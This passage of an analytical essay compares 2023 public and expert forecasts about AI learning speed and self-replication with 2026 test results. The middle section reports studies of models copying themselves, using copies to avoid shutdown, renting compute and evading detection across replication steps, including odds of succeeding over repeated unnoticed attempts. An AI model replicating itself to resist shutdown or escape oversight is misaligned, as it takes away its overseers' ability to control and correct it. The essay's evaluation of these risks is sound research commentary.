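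Over ten weeks, the straight line and constant doubling differ by less than two hours. A year after the November figure, the straight line gives about 11 hours and constant doubling about 50. The bias should therefore matter little in forecasts for the next few months but a lot in forecasts for several years ahead. At first sight, this fits the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the public and the experts gave similar time horizons for the end of 2026 but very different dates for eight-hour tasks.

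Straight-line thinking does not explain why the public's median date for an eight-hour horizon was as late as 2037. The public's median forecast was that the record 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3 hours in the last eight months of 2026. If the record kept rising at that rate, it would reach eight hours in early 2029. The public must therefore have either expected a real slowdown or not connected the two questions. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is about where a straight line through their own 2026 forecast would put it.

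The bias does fit one poll result quite well. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, far more people said AI was developing faster than they had expected than said it was developing more slowly. People who underestimate growth tend to be surprised repeatedly, because each time they correct their estimate of the current level but not of how fast it is changing. Economists have described the same pattern in borrowers, who keep finding that they owe more than they planned.

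The tendency to underestimate growth can't explain why the German public thought that AI would learn faster than humans. If anything, people with this bias should be sceptical of that claim, though they wouldn't need to extrapolate if they believed that AI already learned faster. For "can recreate itself", the bias seems more relevant to the risk rating than to the likelihood. People can judge whether a system could make one copy without thinking about growth, but how dangerous that seems depends partly on whether they imagine a handful of copies or a million.

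### Do people believe that machines learn?

Some experiments suggest that people doubt whether computer programs can learn from experience. These experiments come from research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2023) conclude in *How to overcome algorithm aversion* that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms partly because they believe that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Participants became more willing to rely on an algorithm when the researchers drew attention to its ability to learn.

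In an online experiment reported in *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021), participants made estimates with help from either a person or an algorithm and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Before they had any experience with the adviser, they relied on both kinds equally. After seeing the adviser make errors, they treated the algorithm differently from the person. Showing them that the adviser improved over time offset this effect of familiarity.

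These results seem to conflict with the Aachen survey, in which the public rated only two of the 71 statements as more likely than AI learning faster than humans. A machine that can't learn from a mistake would be unlikely to overtake people at learning.

The wording may account for some of this, because an "algorithm" sounds like a fixed recipe and "artificial intelligence" sounds like something that learns. The Aachen statement was also about AI in ten years, while the experiments were about a particular program giving advice today. People can doubt that a particular program will improve and still expect AI in general to improve.

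People may also mean different things by learning. If a user corrects a chatbot's factual error, the chatbot may well repeat it in a new conversation the next day, so the user has good reason to think it doesn't learn from its mistakes. But the same user may know how much text the chatbot was trained on and how soon a better model will replace it. "Learns faster than humans" can refer to the training or to the pace of new models, and the doubts in the experiments are not about either.

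If this is right, the public's high rating reflects speed and volume more than a machine's ability to improve itself through experience, which is the kind of learning that could contribute to runaway growth. The experiments support this reading only loosely, because both appeared at a different time from the survey and neither asked people to compare how fast AI and humans learn. A researcher could test it by showing people a program that either repeats or corrects its mistakes, then immediately asking them to rate the Aachen statement. If the program's behaviour does not affect the ratings, people are probably not thinking about learning from mistakes when they read the statement.

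### Futures that people can picture

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is based on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest about AI and robots, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none studied a technical subject or worked in IT. Half took part between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

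The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected. This separation helps because people answering a survey may rate a scenario as likely only because it is easy to picture.

The students found it easier to describe bad futures than good ones. Their bad futures included machine uprisings, machine dictatorships and humans becoming superfluous. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" When describing good futures, most students spoke briefly and in general terms about better healthcare or less housework, and the dominant theme was that robots would make life easier. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and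 attribute it to a shortage of stories in which AI turns out well.

Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still brought it up. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Most of them thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem, while six called it completely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. So people who vividly picture an uprising won't necessarily rate one as likely in the next ten years, though they could still rate the risk as high.

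This matches some of the Aachen results. The public doubted that AI would destroy humanity within ten years but still rated the personal risk as fairly high. However, it leaned towards expecting AI that humans can no longer control. That is also a standard film plot, and the students would presumably have put it much further off. Differences in age and country may explain the disagreement.

The imagination gap could also explain why the public rated self-recreation as useless. People might have no particular feeling about a self-copying AI but be unable to think of a use for one, since no well-known story provides an example. Academics could more easily think of a use. Under the affect heuristic, by contrast, a bad feeling about the idea lowers its perceived usefulness. Telling people about a useful case, such as keeping a hospital's software running, could distinguish the two explanations,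 because only the affect heuristic predicts that they would then also see less risk.

The second group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that AI would not create real art soon, if ever, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second round. Some thought recent progress made science fiction look more realistic, while others found that using the tools showed how exaggerated the films were. The Aachen survey took place in 2023, between the two rounds, so its respondents probably included both people who knew AI mainly from films and people who had started using it.

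Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and the method influenced some of the results, because asking for a "very negative future" with robots in it encourages people to mention *Terminator*. The difference between good and bad futures is harder to attribute to the method, because the interviewers asked for both.

A British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), which asked people about four hopeful and four frightening stories about AI, had similar results. In Brauner and colleagues' summary, anxiety was common and only two of the eight stories seemed to offer more benefit than risk. One was AI making life easier, which was also the students' favourite hope.

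News coverage is a less likely source of these fears than film, at least before ChatGPT. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles, in which coverage of AI was generally more positive than negative. In another, of the technology magazine *WIRED*, both positive and negative sentiment grew stronger over time. But these analyses measure the articles' tone, not what readers take from them, and one frightening film may stay in people's minds longer than many cheerful reports about healthcare.

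### Did anyone mention copying?

Vicsek and Pinter do not list self-replication or learning speed among the themes they report. This is a little surprising, since machines that multiply or learn at enormous speed are common in science fiction. Some students may have mentioned them in passing, or taken them for granted as part of an uprising. But when these students imagined AI going wrong, they mostly described a struggle for power and said little about how the machines had become so numerous or capable.

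The same seems to be true of older people and experts. Jensen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, both groups said that AI reflects the values and biases of the people who make it, and both wanted human oversight in high-stakes areas such as healthcare. They worried about secrecy, the profit motive and inequality, and they thought AI was efficient but couldn't replace human empathy. The summary mentions neither copying nor fast learning. The British survey can't show whether people would have brought up either idea, because the researchers chose the eight stories and none was about copying or learning speed.

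If people rarely think of self-replication without a prompt, many of the 200 or so Germans who rated "can recreate itself" probably formed their opinion on the spot. They may have taken it from a film about rebellious machines, which would explain the high risk score. This is an inference, because no one has asked people why they answered a question about self-replication as they did, and the interviews and experiments involved people in other countries answering other questions.

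Some respondents may have pictured robots rather than software. In the British survey, a quarter of participants thought AI meant robots. To them, an AI that recreates itself is a machine that builds another machine from parts, much like the one von Neumann imagined. Such a machine would need metal, motors and a workshop, and would be far slower and easier to notice than a program that copies its files to a rented server.

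## What tests of AI systems show about copying and learning speed

Respondents to the 2023 Aachen survey rated what AI would do within ten years, and about a third of that time had passed by late 2026. Tests of AI systems can already confirm some of what respondents may have had in mind, but the tests can't yet rule anything out, because a system that fails in 2026 may have a successor that passes in 2032.

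### Making a working copy

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, published in December 2024, Pan, Dai and two colleagues tested AI systems built on two language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and concluded that both could already copy themselves. They added that the systems could use this ability to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of copies. They warned that, in the worst case, an uncontrolled population of AIs could take over more computers and "collude with each other against human beings".

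The claim was surprising because these models were smaller and weaker than those in earlier evaluations, which had not found self-replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* makes the same claim and describes how the tests differed. Earlier evaluations divided replication into subtasks and commonly found that models lacked the creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence for some of them. The newer test required models to carry out the whole task.

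The jobs were probably not equally hard, since it would be strange if a weak model could do a whole job when stronger ones fail at its parts. For example, anyone can download Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so a system built on them doesn't need to get its weights out of a guarded data centre.

Autonomous replication is harder than making a running copy, and the warning about an uncontrolled population depends on that harder ability. The tests also don't show that an AI would copy itself without being told to, because the researchers set copying as the task. A system that follows such an instruction arguably hasn't crossed the red line that scientists agreed on in Beijing, which was about copying without explicit human approval. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

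None of these objections counts against the narrower claim that a language model can produce a working copy of itself. If respondents meant this by "can recreate itself", a model seems to have done it within two years of the survey.

### Replicating without help

UK AISI's RepliBench tests the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. UK AISI tried five leading models on 86 tasks and published the first results in 2025. It concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many components of it and were improving rapidly. For example, they could rent computing power from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks.

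UK AISI ran these tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could. According to UK AISI, a model that can't perform the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but a model that performs all of them might still fail to combine them.

In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. UK AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. The models were better at the early steps, getting money and computing power, than at running copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

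A rough calculation shows why a score of 60 percent could still mean failure. Suppose replication takes four steps and the system has an independent 60 percent chance of success at each. Its chance of completing all four is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. But this is only reassuring if failed attempts alert someone. A system that could try ten times unnoticed would have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody knows the real chances, since UK AISI's tasks are simpler than their real counterparts and the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

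The judgment may also be out of date. It covers models released up to October 2025, and the best models of late 2026 do far better on some other tests.

If "recreate" meant building a more able successor, the evidence is more recent but less detailed. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, as its first externally released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not give the model its higher "Critical" rating for self-improvement. The "High" rating is OpenAI's own assessment of what the model can do, and it doesn't show that the model has built a successor. It is probably better evidence about the separate statement "can optimize itself".

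### Learning a language

Whether AI learns language faster than a child depends on whether one counts the time taken or the words needed. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) estimates that a child learning English hears about 10 million words a year and has a vocabulary in the hundreds at age three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The two estimates are not quite consistent, but they are close enough to compare with two well-known older models.

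| Learner | Words heard or used in training | Compared with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 13 | under 100 million | – |
| BERT | about 3.3 billion | at least 33 times as many |
| Chinchilla | about 1.4 trillion | at least 14,000 times as many |

Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 10,000 years to read Chinchilla's training text. Developers can train a model on that much text in weeks or months. So AI learns language in far less time than a child, but it uses thousands of times as many words.

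Newer models haven't closed the gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes current models as typically training on trillions of words. Published estimates of the gap differ. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* puts it at three or four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts it at five to six, using the same figure for children. Five orders of magnitude would require 10 trillion words, so the larger estimate fits only very large training sets or a comparison with a much younger child.

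The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train good language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. One track allows fewer than 100 million words and another fewer than 10 million. The second round received 31 entries, and those that used more computing power tended to do better. Developers can apparently compensate for some of the missing text with more computation, for example by having a model go over the same text many times.

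*Baby Scale* (2026) comes closer to what an individual child hears by training models on transcripts of videos of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this text, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. Results also varied a lot depending on which child's transcripts a model used.

The comparison is not entirely fair to AI. Children also see what people are talking about, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* acknowledges that this may help them a lot. Some of the trillions of words also teach models medicine or programming that no 13-year-old knows. For grammar alone, the gap may be much smaller. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* mentions a model that did well on a test designed for the purpose after only 5 million words of speech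 to children, although the model was specially tuned. But nobody has shown that a model can learn everything a 13-year-old knows from what a 13-year-old has heard.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

People who use AI mostly start with a model that has already had this training, and what matters to them is how quickly it learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this for the ARC Prize Foundation, made up of 135 simple computer games. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People who had never seen the games solved all of them.

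The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each level is

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the test measures sample efficiency rather than time. A score of 62.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that the AI solved 62.7 percent of the games.

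| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | official setup |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | official setup |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | official setup |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies' models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that similar memory settings made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

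Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher score because rival developers can't use OpenAI's harness. That is a good reason not to rank companies by that score. But it may be the fairer figure for comparing AI with people, because someone playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to rely on notes.

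By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results can come from either harness, and the 99.95 percent listed for GPT-6 matches its result with the Provider Adapter. The new scores therefore don't show that the like-for-like record has risen from 62.7 to 100 percent.

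With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even if an AI eventually solved the games. Its baseline came from tests of about 500 members of the public and was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out people who gave up makes the human figure look better. But in March The Decoder had described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players, which Astra would probably have beaten less often.

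The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. By comparison, ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted.

Astra turned what it saw into compact rules about how objects behave and used them to plan. Language models failed at the games in *Language and Experience*. Those games were different, but the result is no longer a good guide to what the best models can do.

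It is less clear how unfamiliar the ARC-AGI-3 games were to the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. These results don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test, and they don't show how familiar the games were to GPT-6 Astra. But practice on similar games could make a model seem to learn a new one quickly, as it would for a person.

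ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn at work or from each other.

### New versions and shared skills

New models can quickly outperform the ones they replace. On ARC-AGI-3, xAI's Grok scored 0.32 percent in July 2026, 2.11 percent in August and 10.05 percent in September, each time with a new version, according to ARC Prize. Meta's Muse Spark Open trailed the leaders with 0.42 percent in October, so "AI" could mean a system that does very badly at these games or one that does better than most people.

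UK AISI found similar progress in other areas. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, models' success rate rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent in mid-2025. On its open-ended biology questions, models did clearly worse than biologists with PhDs in 2022 and much better than them in 2025. A PhD can easily take three years, so a series of models can pass from below expert level to above it in about the time a student needs to become an expert. However, this compares several models and the engineers who trained them with one student. UK AISI also notes that models can write a laboratory protocol in seconds that takes an expert several hours, but this shows how fast they work rather than how fast they learn.

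Identical copies of a model already share their skills, so it is more interesting to test whether different models can share them. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 with the help of manuals from GPT-5.6, slightly above a human baseline of 95.4. These results come from a company's own announcement, and the human players had no manuals. The experiment shows that models can pass on what they have learned, but not that they do it faster than people, who can also learn from manuals.

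Shared knowledge may also be of little use on other tasks. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

### Scoring the 2023 expectations

The table gives a verdict for each meaning as of late 2026.

| What respondents may have meant | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| AI can copy its own files | Yes, before the survey |
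| AI can make a working copy of itself when told to | Yes, if Pan and colleagues' results hold up |
| AI can obtain money and computers and replicate without help | Not shown, and UK AISI considered it unlikely in 2025 |
| AI can build a more able successor | Unclear without a rule on how much human help to allow |
| AI learns in less time than people | Yes for some skills, before the survey |
| AI learns a language from fewer words than a child | No, current models need thousands of times as many |
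| AI learns an unfamiliar game in fewer attempts | Yes on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, uncertain elsewhere |
| AI improves quickly from one version to the next | Yes on many tests, but the comparison with human learning is loose |
| AI shares a new skill among its copies | Yes, before the survey |

Under most of these meanings of "learns faster than humans", the evidence favours respondents who answered on the "will happen" side. The German public, with a likelihood score of 60.5, and the academics, with 42.0, both leaned that way. The public was more confident, but the difference could be due to chance and doesn't show that the public forecasts better. A respondent who took the phrase to mean learning from as few words as a child needs could have ticked "will not happen" and be right in 2033.

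The scores for "can recreate itself" were 21.2 for the public and 12.0 for the academics, not far from the middle of the scale. These scores were too cautious if respondents had in mind a working copy on a machine that someone else provides, but they still look reasonable for autonomous replication. Some of the academics probably were thinking of autonomous replication, but the answers don't show how many, so neither group's score can be judged right or wrong.

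The public and experts both thought AI was more likely to learn faster than people than to recreate itself, and this order is easier to judge than their scores. If the two statements are read loosely, both were already true in 2023, so the order is meaningless. Under stricter readings, the order has held up so far. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn unfamiliar games, while the available tests had not shown a system that could replicate in the real world without help.
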